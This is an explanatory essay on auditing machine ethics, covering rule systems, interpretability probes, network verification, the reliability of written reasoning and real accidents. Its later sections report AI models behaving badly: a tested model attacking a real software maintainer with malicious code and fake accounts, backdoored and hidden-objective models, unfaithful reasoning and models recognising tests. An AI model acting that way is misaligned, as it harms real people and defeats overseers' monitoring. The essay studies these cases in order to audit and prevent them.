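It is easy to write rules with such a fault. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a version of the smart home that would not evacuate people during a fire. It followed the principle of double effect, an idea from Catholic theology which, among other things, forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. The developers gave people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. When a fire broke out in the dark, people needed the lights on to see their way out. Turning on the lights was therefore a bad means to a good end, so the rules forbade the evacuation.

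Each line of that model looks sensible, and even its developers missed the problem. Dennis and Fisher conclude that verification is still needed when the people affected have approved the rules. They distinguish between proving that a program applies its ethical theory correctly and proving that it makes the right choice in particular scenarios. The first kind of proof would not have revealed the fault in this house, because the house applied the principle of double effect faithfully. The second kind would have revealed it, using a property such as "always choose to evacuate if there is a fire".

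### Checking the rules against an expert

A scenario check can find an omission only if somebody thinks of the right scenario. In *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, Dyoub and Lisi (2025) describe a more systematic way to look for omissions. They tried it on a care robot whose patient refuses her medicine. The robot can accept the refusal, try again later or try again now.

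Their rules use *fuzzy logic*, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. The robot rates the severity of the patient's illness and her mental condition, works out the risk of harm from these ratings, and chooses an action to match. The rules number 12 when written in their simplest form.

Dyoub and Lisi checked the rules by turning them into a *Petri net*, a diagram with a circle for each condition and a bar for each rule. A token in a circle marks that condition as true. When all of a rule's conditions have tokens, the rule puts a token on its conclusion. A program traced which arrangements of tokens can follow from which, and found none of the four kinds of structural error it can detect this way: missing links between rules, contradictions, circular rules and redundant rules.

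Dyoub and Lisi then compared the rules with a reference model of the kind that experts in the field would draw up. The model included a third factor, the long-term consequences of not taking the medicine, which the robot's rules left out. The rules had passed the first check because they covered all nine combinations of severity and mental condition, but no structural check could reveal that a factor their writers had not thought of also mattered.

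After adding the missing factor and a missing rule, Dyoub and Lisi ran two numerical tests from the reference model. In the first, the illness was "highly severe" to degree 0.9 and the patient's mental condition "bad" to degree 0.8. To pass, the rules had to give a "high" risk rating to a degree above 0.7, and they gave 0.72. A robot that rates the patient this way will therefore also rate the risk as high, but the test doesn't check whether she is really that ill.

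In the second test, the robot should have favoured trying again later, also to a degree above 0.7, but the rules produced only 0.64. The model therefore still contained an error after it had passed the structural check and gained the missing factor, and finding that error required an outside standard. However, an expert's reference model can also have gaps, and neither check would detect the omission of a factor that both the programmers and the expert had overlooked.

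## Why is a trained neural network harder to audit?

Researchers could prove theorems about the beliefs of the aircraft, the robot and the smart home because each program keeps its beliefs in a list, under names that people chose. The list can also help an investigator examine a past decision. For example, if the ward robot walked away while Ann stood at the top of the stairs, the investigator could use the list to check whether the robot believed she was in danger.

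With a belief base, the investigator can look this up. If the log for that second contains `danger(ann)`, the robot believed she was in danger and left anyway, which suggests a bad rule. If the log doesn't contain it, the robot did not believe she was in danger, though it may have had no evidence either way. The investigator can trust the log because the rule for leaving people uses the same list of beliefs that the investigator reads.

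Now suppose a neural network controls the robot. The network passes the camera image through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds them up and passes on the results, called *activations*. The investigator can record every activation, but none is labelled with what it represents. To answer the question about Ann, the investigator has to find a pattern of activations that might stand for danger, test whether it tracks danger, and then change it to see whether the robot's conduct changes.

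### Finding a candidate

Single activations rarely have one clear meaning, so researchers usually look for *directions*. A direction is a fixed set of weights for adding up the activations in a layer. One way to find a candidate is to average the activations over many scenes with a person in danger, then subtract the average over many safe scenes.

Another method, which needs no labelled scenes, is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each set of activations from a few entries, called *features*, in a very large dictionary of directions. A person then labels a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

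A feature's label is a guess, since a feature that is most active on pictures of people near stairs might be responding to handrails. McDermott's warning about naming a procedure "UNDERSTAND" applies even more strongly here, because a symbolic program at least has rules we can read to see what makes it add a belief. A search for a danger feature can also fail even though the network represents danger, for example because the dictionary has split it into separate features for falls, fires and traffic.

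### Testing it with a probe

A *probe* is a small model that tries to read one fact from the activations. The commonest kind is linear:

```
p = σ(w · h + b)
```

Here `h` is the list of activations, `w` is the direction, `b` is a constant, and the function σ turns the total into a probability. The investigator fits `w` and `b` on labelled scenes, then tests the probe on scenes that were not used for fitting.

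Probes can work well. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello without showing it a board. A probe could still recover the contents of each square from the network's activations, with an error rate as low as 1.7%.

This probe was fairly complicated, though, and a probe with enough capacity can work out an answer that the network never computes. A linear probe is less prone to this, but it got about a fifth of the squares wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg explained why in 2023. The linear probe had been trained to label pieces "black" or "white", while the network represented them as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move. Linear probes worked once the researchers trained them on those labels instead. A poor result may therefore mean that the investigator chose the wrong labels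 for information the network does represent.

Researchers have also used probes to detect misbehaviour. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic tested one on models that it had deliberately trained to misbehave, for instance by writing insecure code, when they encountered a hidden trigger. It built the probe from two texts containing the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", one followed by "yes" and the other by "no". The probe detected when the models were about to misbehave, but Anthropic left open whether it would work on a model that had become deceptive without being deliberately trained to.

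In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) used more natural cases, such as a model that conceals insider trading. When they set their probe to raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive ones, but they still judged it inadequate as a robust defence. At that false-alarm rate, a probe monitoring a ward robot that made one decision a second would raise more than 800 false alarms a day.

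The question about Ann raises a further difficulty because nobody has labels for what the network represented as true. The investigator instead labels the training scenes by whether the person really *was* in danger. The network's representation usually matches the facts, so the probe will look accurate. The two differ when the network has made a mistake, and those are the cases an investigator most needs to understand.

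### Changing it to see what happens

Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present. The network might represent danger but ignore it when choosing where to go. To find out, the investigator reruns the decision with the candidate direction strengthened, removed or replaced. If the robot now stays with Ann, the direction can affect what it does. Li and colleagues tested their Othello network this way by editing its activations to change a piece on the represented board. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

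Brachman and Levesque's program allowed the same kind of test, since deleting the sentence about vegetation stopped it from answering "green". Changing a direction in a network is less precise than deleting a sentence because it may change several things at once. If the direction represents both danger and handrails, the investigator alters both. A very large change can also put the network into a state that no real input would produce, so the resulting behaviour may reveal little about how the network normally operates. Some interventions work by activating a pathway that was inactive in the original run.

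An intervention that doesn't change the robot's behavior can also mislead. Networks often have several routes to the same output, and later layers sometimes compensate when a researcher disables an earlier one. The robot might therefore behave the same way even though the direction contributed to its original decision.

### What the best methods leave unexplained

It now seems possible to extract the explanations Bremner and colleagues wanted from neural networks for at least some decisions, though in 2019 they thought this virtually impossible. The best-known demonstration is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which examined Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

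The team replaced part of the model with a substitute built from 30 million features, then traced which features affected which others on a particular prompt. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active between the ones for Dallas and the answer, Austin. The researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This explains one answer, including an intermediate step that the model never wrote down, and the result of the swap supports the explanation.

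The researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In the companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (2025), a substitute model of this kind matched the original's output in only about half of cases. Even a satisfying diagram can omit an important step. To make the diagrams balance, the team added "error" nodes, which carry whatever the features fail to capture. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, and these determine which earlier words the model uses at each point.

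These figures don't convert neatly into a percentage of the computation explained, and there is no agreed way to calculate one. The unexplained part matters more in a safety case than in most science, because a rare decision to leave someone in danger may depend on it even if features account for nearly everything in an ordinary decision.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, another 2025 study, came closer to a real audit. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit known quirks of an automated grader, such as a supposed tendency to score recipes higher if they included chocolate, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then examined the model without being told what was wrong with it. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only send it prompts, did not. This suggests that such access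 helps auditors, but the teams knew there was something to find. An auditor who finds nothing in an ordinary model can't tell whether it has no hidden objective or the audit missed one.

Progress has also been uneven. Also in 2025, a Google DeepMind team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than plain linear probes at detecting unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests, and the team moved effort away from sparse autoencoders.

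Newer methods try to put activations into words. Anthropic has described "activation oracles", which are language models trained to answer questions about activations in ordinary language. An investigator could ask one whether the network represented Ann as being in danger. A related method from 2026 trains one model to describe activations and a second to rebuild them from the description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward true or readable descriptions, so its developers checked their findings by other means. In both methods, the answer comes from another trained network, whose reliability also needs testing.

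### Proofs about networks

Formal verification of neural networks avoids the question of what the activations mean. Researchers specify a range of inputs and prove that no input in the range produces a forbidden output. A tiny network shows how this works:

```
h1 = max(0, x)
h2 = max(0, -x)
y  = h1 + h2
```

Suppose `x` lies between −1 and 1, and the goal is to prove that `y` never exceeds 1. A quick method calculates the range of each unit in turn. Both `h1` and `h2` lie between 0 and 1, so the method can only show that `y` is at most 2, and the proof fails. This limit is too high because the two units are never positive together. The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases. If `x` is at least 0, `h2` is 0 and `y` is at most 1. If `x` is at most 0, `h1` is 0 and the same limit holds. Together, the two cases prove the claim for all of the infinitely many values of `x` between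 −1 and 1.

Every split can double the number of cases, so 300 such units could in principle require 2 to the power of 300 cases. *Reluplex* (2017), by Katz, Barrett and colleagues, needed far fewer to verify networks of 300 units for an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance system. It proved, for example, that if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn. Verifiers have since become far more powerful. α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025, can handle some networks with millions of weights, but large language models have hundreds of billions.

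Besides their size, networks can be hard to audit because some situations are hard to describe in terms of their inputs. The collision-avoidance networks receive five numbers, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft, so "near and approaching from the left" is easy to write as a range of inputs, but nobody can write "a person in danger" as a range of pixel values. Proofs about image networks therefore usually cover small changes to one picture, for instance that the answer stays the same if each pixel gets at most slightly lighter or darker. Such a proof about one picture of a stairwell doesn't cover a picture of the same stairwell from a different angle.

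One advantage of proofs about neural networks over the proofs about BDI agents is that they can start from the sensor input, whereas the theorem about the smart home starts from the belief that there is a fire.

### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. An investigator can search this text for the word "danger" much as one would search a log. But a BDI agent's rules can use only what is in its belief base, while a language model's next action comes from all of its activations. The text influences those activations, but no stated rule determines how.

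Lindsey and colleagues found a harmless example of the gap between a model's explanation and its computation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the sum while another computed its last digit. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its explanation was the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues measured how often a model's written reasoning omits something that influenced its answer. They added hints to test questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, an investigator reading the transcript would have found a plausible explanation that did not mention the hint.

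A model can add two small numbers without writing anything, but it may need written reasoning as working memory for a long task. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) found that when a task was hard enough to require written reasoning, models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor. The reasoning should therefore be most informative about long, complicated plans, which are also the plans that worry people most.

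### A model that called its own attack harmful

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 on a security exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left the internet connected. In one run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project, created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, and referred to the people it was targeting as "personas". According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

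Did it take the maintainer to be a real person when it attacked? This is the question about Ann in another form, and AISI's August paper, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, called the answer uncertain. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tried to settle it by experiment:

1. They took a summary of the model's earlier work from just before it submitted the malicious code. Models use such summaries on long tasks to save space.
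2. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the internet was real.
3. They let the model resume the task from the edited summary, with a simulator standing in for the internet.
4. Separately, starting from the same summary, they asked the model direct questions, such as whether an attack would harm a real person.

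Once there were about four additions, the model usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still carried out or prepared the attack in every sample. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it did so in 3 of 25 samples.

A BDI agent could not attack a target it believed to be real if its attack rule required the belief that the target was simulated. The entry that answered the investigator's question would also stop the rule from applying. With a language model, the investigator's question is a new input that produces new activations. The answer "this would harm a real person" therefore doesn't show that the model had reached this conclusion during the task and overridden it, since the question may have prompted the conclusion. Across the models tested, 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about real-world harm.

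The results also depended on how the question was worded. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in conditions where they answered that a real person would be harmed. When the question was instead whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5 and two other Claude models showed a clear gap between answer and conduct. A belief base can also give different answers to different queries, but an auditor can use its rules to work out why.

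Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for treating the maintainer as simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files in their projects. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that would let the task continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded it, but they lacked the information about training to check this.

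In a separate set of 100 invented scenarios, models often wrote in one place that the internet services were real and in another that they were simulated. A logic program with explicit negation would have flagged the contradiction, but the language models continued without flagging it.

Invalid reasoning of this kind can make a readable record misleading to a monitor. Anthropic found similar biased reasoning in incidents during its own tests, and the company's monitor would probably have missed one of them because the model's text justified its actions. Yet the written reasoning also made AISI's study possible. Järviniemi and colleagues describe it as crucial to understanding the incident, but concede that they had no clear way to verify it.

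Newer models behaved better in the 100 scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Claude models also suspected much more often that they were being tested for misbehaviour, so the researchers could not tell whether the models had improved or were behaving well because they had recognised the test. A BDI agent that behaved well only when tested would need a rule with a condition such as `being_tested`, and an inspector could search for that condition.

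### What an outside evaluator could conclude

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a company's case for a large network without a proof, using a structured argument built from graded judgements. One claim is that the company's models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. The company supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, the way it trained the current ones and its test results. One limitation listed in the report is that models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks.

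METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had been low as of July. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

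Reassurance based on models' limited capabilities stops being valid as they improve. The review was also limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

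More access would help, but auditors would still lack a standard to audit against. Bremner and colleagues ran a model checker on a stated property, which METR could not do. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control.

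### Should people have avoided black boxes?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the classic argument for training models that people can read in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Many researchers were then building simple models to explain complicated ones after the fact. Rudin objected that such an explanation must sometimes be wrong, because if it always agreed with the original model, it could replace that model. In one example of a readable model, a short list of rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary system used in American courts.

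This advice has held up fairly well for tables of meaningful data such as criminal records. Large networks spread anyway, because nobody has found a readable set of rules that recognises a person in a photograph or holds a conversation as well as they do. Researchers have instead tried to make the networks more readable. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, trained small language models with nearly all their weights fixed at zero. The parts responsible for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of mark, were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar quality, and researchers could follow some of them step by step. But these models need far more computation to train and run than ordinary ones of the same ability.

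Rudin's comparison works because both models perform the whole task from the same data. Comparisons between symbolic robots and neural networks often don't meet this condition. The robot of Bremner and colleagues had a readable belief that a person was in danger, but it was given the positions and danger labels that the belief was based on. On a real ward, a trained network would probably have to recognise Ann and the stairwell, and detect that she was about to fall. An investigator could still look up `danger(ann)` easily, but to find out why the entry was missing, they would have to examine that network with the same probes and interventions as before.

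The symbolic layer would still reduce the investigator's work. A network that only identifies who is near what has a narrower task than one that also selects the robot's action, and people can check its output against the scene. The investigator can then follow every step from that output to the robot's choice.

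## How can correct reasoning still lead to wrong conduct?

Suppose an investigator follows every step from the ward robot's beliefs to its actions and finds no mistake, yet Ann has fallen down the stairs. There are three places to look for the fault:

- A recorded fact was false. For example, the camera mistook Ann for a nurse, and the robot doesn't warn nurses.
- The facts were true, but the rules left out a consequence. The robot knew that Ann was leaning on a trolley and that it was about to move the trolley, but it had no rule from which to derive that she would lose her balance.
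- The robot had no word for what was there. The floor was wet, and its vocabulary covered people and stairwells but not water.

A better camera would have prevented the mistake about the nurse, but it would not have helped with the trolley. It would have helped with the wet floor only if somebody had also added a word for water.

### Symbols and what they stand for

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them, and not just to the people who read them. He compared what he called the symbol grounding problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more Chinese words. Similarly, the ward robot's rules connect `hazard` to `danger` and `danger` to `warn`, but nothing in them connects `stairwell` to an actual flight of stairs. According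 to *Machines of Meaning* (2024), the designer of a classical AI system does all the grounding.

Harnad proposed building category names bottom-up from the system's sensory representations. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes his proposal as a hybrid of symbolic AI and neural networks.

Harnad's question is about meaning, while a regulator mostly cares about accuracy. A robot that records `near(ann, stairwell)` exactly when Ann is near the stairwell would be fine for the ward even if the symbols meant nothing to it. Even with properly grounded symbols, a robot could still mistake a laundry bag for Ann, just as people misidentify each other although their concepts are presumably grounded. The robot needs a reliable detector, and nobody can find out how reliable the detector is by reading the rules.

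Ronald Arkin's ethical governor for weapons depends on such a detector, because its rules are useless unless it can tell soldiers from civilians. Dennis and Fisher quote Arkin's team calling accurate target discrimination "a major assumption of this research", and note that the team's case studies supplied the facts about targets in advance. The governor receives a label, such as "combatant", and a measure of certainty for each possible target. It rules out an attack if the certainty is below a threshold that people set before the mission.

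This is a sensible precaution, but it works only if the system's certainty is accurate. If the system is 95% certain that a farmer carrying a spade is a soldier, a 90% threshold does not protect the farmer. The governor also needs evidence before it can apply a prohibition. Its rule against attacking near cultural landmarks does not protect a museum that is missing from its data.

Dennis and Fisher found that the other ethical robots they surveyed were also given their facts or gathered them in very simple ways. They consider this area particularly under-explored. A later governor by Arkin has the harder task of monitoring conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers and deciding when to step in, using cues such as raised voices. But a caregiver may raise their voice because they are angry or because the patient is hard of hearing.

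### The red tower

A robot can also have all its facts right but fail to work out what its own action will do. Gordon Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* (2012), illustrated this with a thought experiment that keeps the ethics very simple. A robot called M1 is in a room with several towers of soda cans. Its only ethical rule is that it must not knock down a tower that does not belong to its operator. The red tower belongs to somebody who is away, and the operator owns the rest.

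The operator tells M1 to knock down the red tower, and M1 correctly refuses. The operator then steers M1 in front of the tower and tells it to go straight. M1 drives into the tower and destroys it.

Briggs gives no code, but in the notation of the ward robot M1's rules might look like this:

```
forbidden(A) if knocks_down(A, T) and not owns(operator, T).
survives(T, A) if standing(T) and not knocks_down(A, T).
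knocks_down(demolish(T), T).
```

Only the last line states what knocks a tower down, and it mentions only the command to demolish. When the order is `go_straight`, the program cannot derive that the red tower will fall, so it does not derive that the action is forbidden. Worse, it derives that the red tower will survive, because the second rule uses negation as failure. This prediction is false, but an inspector reading the log would find that each step in its derivation is valid.

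One more line fixes this case:

```
knocks_down(go_straight, T) if in_front(T).
```

Briggs then asks what happens if the red tower is hidden behind another one, or if a neighbouring tower topples into it. Each new ability, such as throwing things or moving and repainting towers, creates more ways to destroy the red tower, and the programmer has to anticipate all of them.

### Three problems about actions

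Briggs calls all of this the *frame problem*, as philosophers often do. AI researchers use the term more narrowly and distinguish it from the *ramification problem* and the *qualification problem*.

The frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, is the problem of specifying what an action doesn't change. When M1 turns left, the red tower is still standing, still red and still owned by somebody else, but these facts don't follow in ordinary logic from a description of turning left. Somebody would have to add a line for every pair of an action and a fact it doesn't affect. With 20 actions and 100 facts, that could mean nearly 2,000 lines.

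The usual solution is a default rule that a fact stays true unless something makes it false, as in M1's rule for `survives`. Researchers had good general versions of this default by the end of the 1980s, so the narrow frame problem is no longer much of an obstacle. But the default is a closed-world assumption about change, because it treats any change the robot can't derive as not having happened. If Ann was in bed at nine o'clock and nobody has reported her getting up, a robot relying on the default will still conclude that she is in bed at ten.

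A careless choice of facts can undo the solution. Suppose M1 stores the rule "the red tower belongs to the absent owner" and the operator tells it to paint the tower green. Repainting the tower should not change who owns it, but M1 has recorded ownership by colour, so it may now conclude that the tower belongs to the operator.

The ramification problem is about an action's indirect effects. M1 may knock down the green tower, which belongs to the operator, but the green tower may fall onto the red one. Driving straight is a simpler case. Its direct effect is that M1 ends up somewhere else, and the heap of cans is a consequence. Listing every indirect effect under every action would be hopeless, since the effects depend on how the room is arranged. A more economical approach is to write general laws:

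```
falls(T) if pushed(T).
falls(T) if falls(S) and within_reach(S, T).
```

These two rules cover a chain of falling towers of any length, whatever started it, but they don't cover a tower that falls because M1's motor shakes the table, unless somebody thought to include vibration.

The frame problem and the problem of indirect effects make each other worse. The default that solves the frame problem treats every fact as still true unless a rule makes it false, so if the rule for a harmful indirect effect is missing, the robot assumes that the harm will not happen.

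The qualification problem is that nobody can list every condition an action needs in order to work. If M1 detects the red tower in its way and turns left, it will avoid the tower only if the wheels grip the floor, the battery holds out, no can is jammed under the robot, nobody pushes it, and so on. Designers therefore usually let the robot assume that an action will work unless it has a recorded reason to expect otherwise. The uncrewed aircraft in the earlier verification study made this kind of assumption when it treated its brakes as working because no sensor had reported a failure. M1 can have an accurate belief about what turning left should do and still hit the tower because a wheel slipped.

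Adding more rules helps the robot foresee consequences it would otherwise miss, but it also gives the robot more to work out before it can move. Briggs retells a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett about three robots. The first fails because it misses an obvious implication of its action. The second is too busy drawing irrelevant conclusions to do anything, and the third is too busy listing the conclusions it has decided to ignore. Briggs worries that a military robot might be computing millions of ways its operators could misuse it while an enemy attacks. That risk might lead the people in charge to leave out the ethical component.

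### Lying to the robot

In the next part of the thought experiment, Briggs supposes that the programmers have added the rule about driving straight, and that the robot believes whatever its operator says. The operator tells the robot that its sensor is faulty and that the tower ahead is green. The robot drives into the red tower.

The programmers build a second version of the robot that checks its sensors and trusts them over the operator. This time the operator says that the tower's former owner has given it away. The robot's sensors cannot detect who owns a tower, so it cannot check the claim, and it destroys the tower again.

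Here the rules about actions are adequate, but the machine acts on a false belief, as it did when the camera mistook Ann for a nurse. A camera's mistakes don't depend on the ethical rules, whereas a liar can choose the one false belief that removes the prohibition. Readable rules make this easier, because anyone who can read "a tower that does not belong to your operator" knows to lie about ownership.

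A third version stops believing the operator altogether after an unethical order. This defeats the liar, but it also makes the robot useless to an honest person who forgot which tower was which, because it won't accept their explanation. Briggs suggests that the robot could instead state the consequence ("if I go straight, I will knock down the red tower") and ask whether the operator still wants it to go ahead. To use the answer, the robot would have to judge the operator's honesty, largely from other things the operator had said. Briggs offers no full solution but sees no reason in principle why one couldn't exist.

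### A pedestrian in Tempe

A real accident shows what can happen when a machine's categories don't fit what is in front of it. On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own experimental driving system, and a human operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

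The car is relevant here because its software sorted each object it detected into one of a few categories (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other") and used the category to predict where the object would go. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Unlike a symbolic ethical robot, the car had no ethical rules or BDI beliefs, and nobody had proved anything about its choices.

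The software first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. It then classified her as follows:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between standing still and along the next lane |
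| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, directly ahead |

She was walking across the road the whole time, but the software never predicted that path. Whenever it changed her category, it treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions, so it had no movement to project forward. If it kept the same category for long enough, it predicted that she would move as such objects usually do, which for vehicles and bicycles means along the road.

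The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but by then it could not avoid the pedestrian without braking harder than its design allowed. Uber had also programmed it to wait one second before braking in emergencies, to guard against false alarms and give the operator time to take over. It then sounded an alert and began planning a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour. Its driving system had reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

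The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. She had been streaming a video on her phone, and would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity if she had been paying attention. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, the state's weak oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. Uber had switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking during tests, which removed another safeguard.

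The crash is only partly an example of a missing word. The software had a category for pedestrians and failed to apply it, which is an ordinary false classification. If it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, it might have predicted her path from her speed. But it had no way to assign a pedestrian the *goal* of crossing away from a crosswalk. People at Uber knew that pedestrians did this. The company's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators reported occasionally meeting people who crossed in the middle of the block, and their training covered jaywalkers.

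A catch-all category for objects a machine can't identify is useful only if the machine becomes more careful when using it. Uber's designers provided such a category, "other," but the software assumed that any object in it was standing still and did not count the object as a possible obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its category changed and to allow for jaywalking. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber then ran the recorded sensor data through a newer version of the software in a simulation. The newer version classified the woman correctly and began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. It also contained other improvements, so the simulation can't show how much difference each change would have made.

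A symbolic robot with the same gap would have been no safer. A model checker that tried every combination of categories and goals would not have tried "pedestrian crossing in the middle of the block", because it builds its combinations from its vocabulary. Dropping the closed-world assumption would not have helped by itself either, because an open-world program can leave a question undecided only if its vocabulary can express that question.

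### The moon over Greenland

Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, asked whether proving a warning system's program correct would have helped prevent a false alarm in 1960. On October 5 of that year, an American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Its radar had picked up the rising moon. Officers doubted the warning, partly because the system was new and partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

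*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) argued that a proof would probably not have revealed the problem at Thule. Programmers first form a *model*, a simplified description of the world containing the things they think matter, and then write the program in terms of that model. A program for giving drugs might include the patient's weight and ignore their taste in music. A proof of correctness covers only the relationship between the program and the model, not the one between the model and the world. The program at Thule may have perfectly matched a model that left out the moon.

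Smith did not think more careful modelling would remove the difficulty. A model has to leave things out, or nobody could reason with it, but an action takes place in the whole world, including the parts the model omits. When a robot injects a drug, the drug acts on the actual patient, who may differ from the robot's description. Smith also mentions traffic lights that detect cars by their metal and often fail to detect bicycles.

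The specification a program is proved against can itself be wrong. Smith imagines a program that must find two numbers that multiply to a given number. Given 14, it answers 1 and 14, which meets the specification but isn't what anybody wanted. The programmer rules out 1, and the program offers −1 and −14. *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice*, from the newsletter Computer Things, discusses a newer case, in which programmers proved that small programs for padding text to a given width were correct. One program adds too few dashes in front of a Hebrew letter with several marks attached, because of how computers store such characters.

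Smith therefore wanted to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency", because a proof shows only that two formal descriptions agree. That term would also fit the theorems about the smart home and the aircraft. Simulations have the same limit, in Smith's view, because their designers build them from the same kind of model. He conceded that trying to prove a program correct is very useful, because it forces people to spell out their model, and they often find mistakes as they do so.

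### Fetzer's objection

The philosopher James Fetzer made a more radical claim three years later in *Program verification* (Fetzer, 1988). He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure. But a program running on a computer, he said, is a physical cause of physical events, and nobody can deduce with certainty how a physical thing will behave. He concluded that program verification, as a completely reliable way to guarantee performance, "is not even a theoretical possibility."

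Smith's objection is mainly about the world around the machine, while Fetzer's is about the machine itself. Fetzer's would apply even if the ward robot had a perfect description of the hospital, because a memory chip might fail and turn `danger(ann)` into something else.

Fetzer's article infuriated many computer scientists. A letter published in *Editorial Process Verification* accused him of misrepresenting the field by claiming that its purpose was to provide an absolute guarantee. The logician Jon Barwise was more sympathetic. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), he replied that program verification is applied mathematics and has the same limits as other applied mathematics. Its theorems are true of the world if its assumptions are, and usually no one can prove the assumptions, but engineers still use mathematics to build bridges. Barwise thought that models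 of computers were better than most, since people design computers and understand them fairly well.

Barwise also quoted the computer scientist Tony Hoare as saying that all the consequences of running a program can in principle be deduced from its text. A reader, Richard Dudley, pointed out that Hoare had written about running a program "in any given environment", and that Barwise had left out that phrase. Barwise replied that the phrase could mean either the real environment or a mathematical model of it. Deduction can settle what happens in the model, but Smith had asked whether the real environment matches the model.

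### Finding the fault

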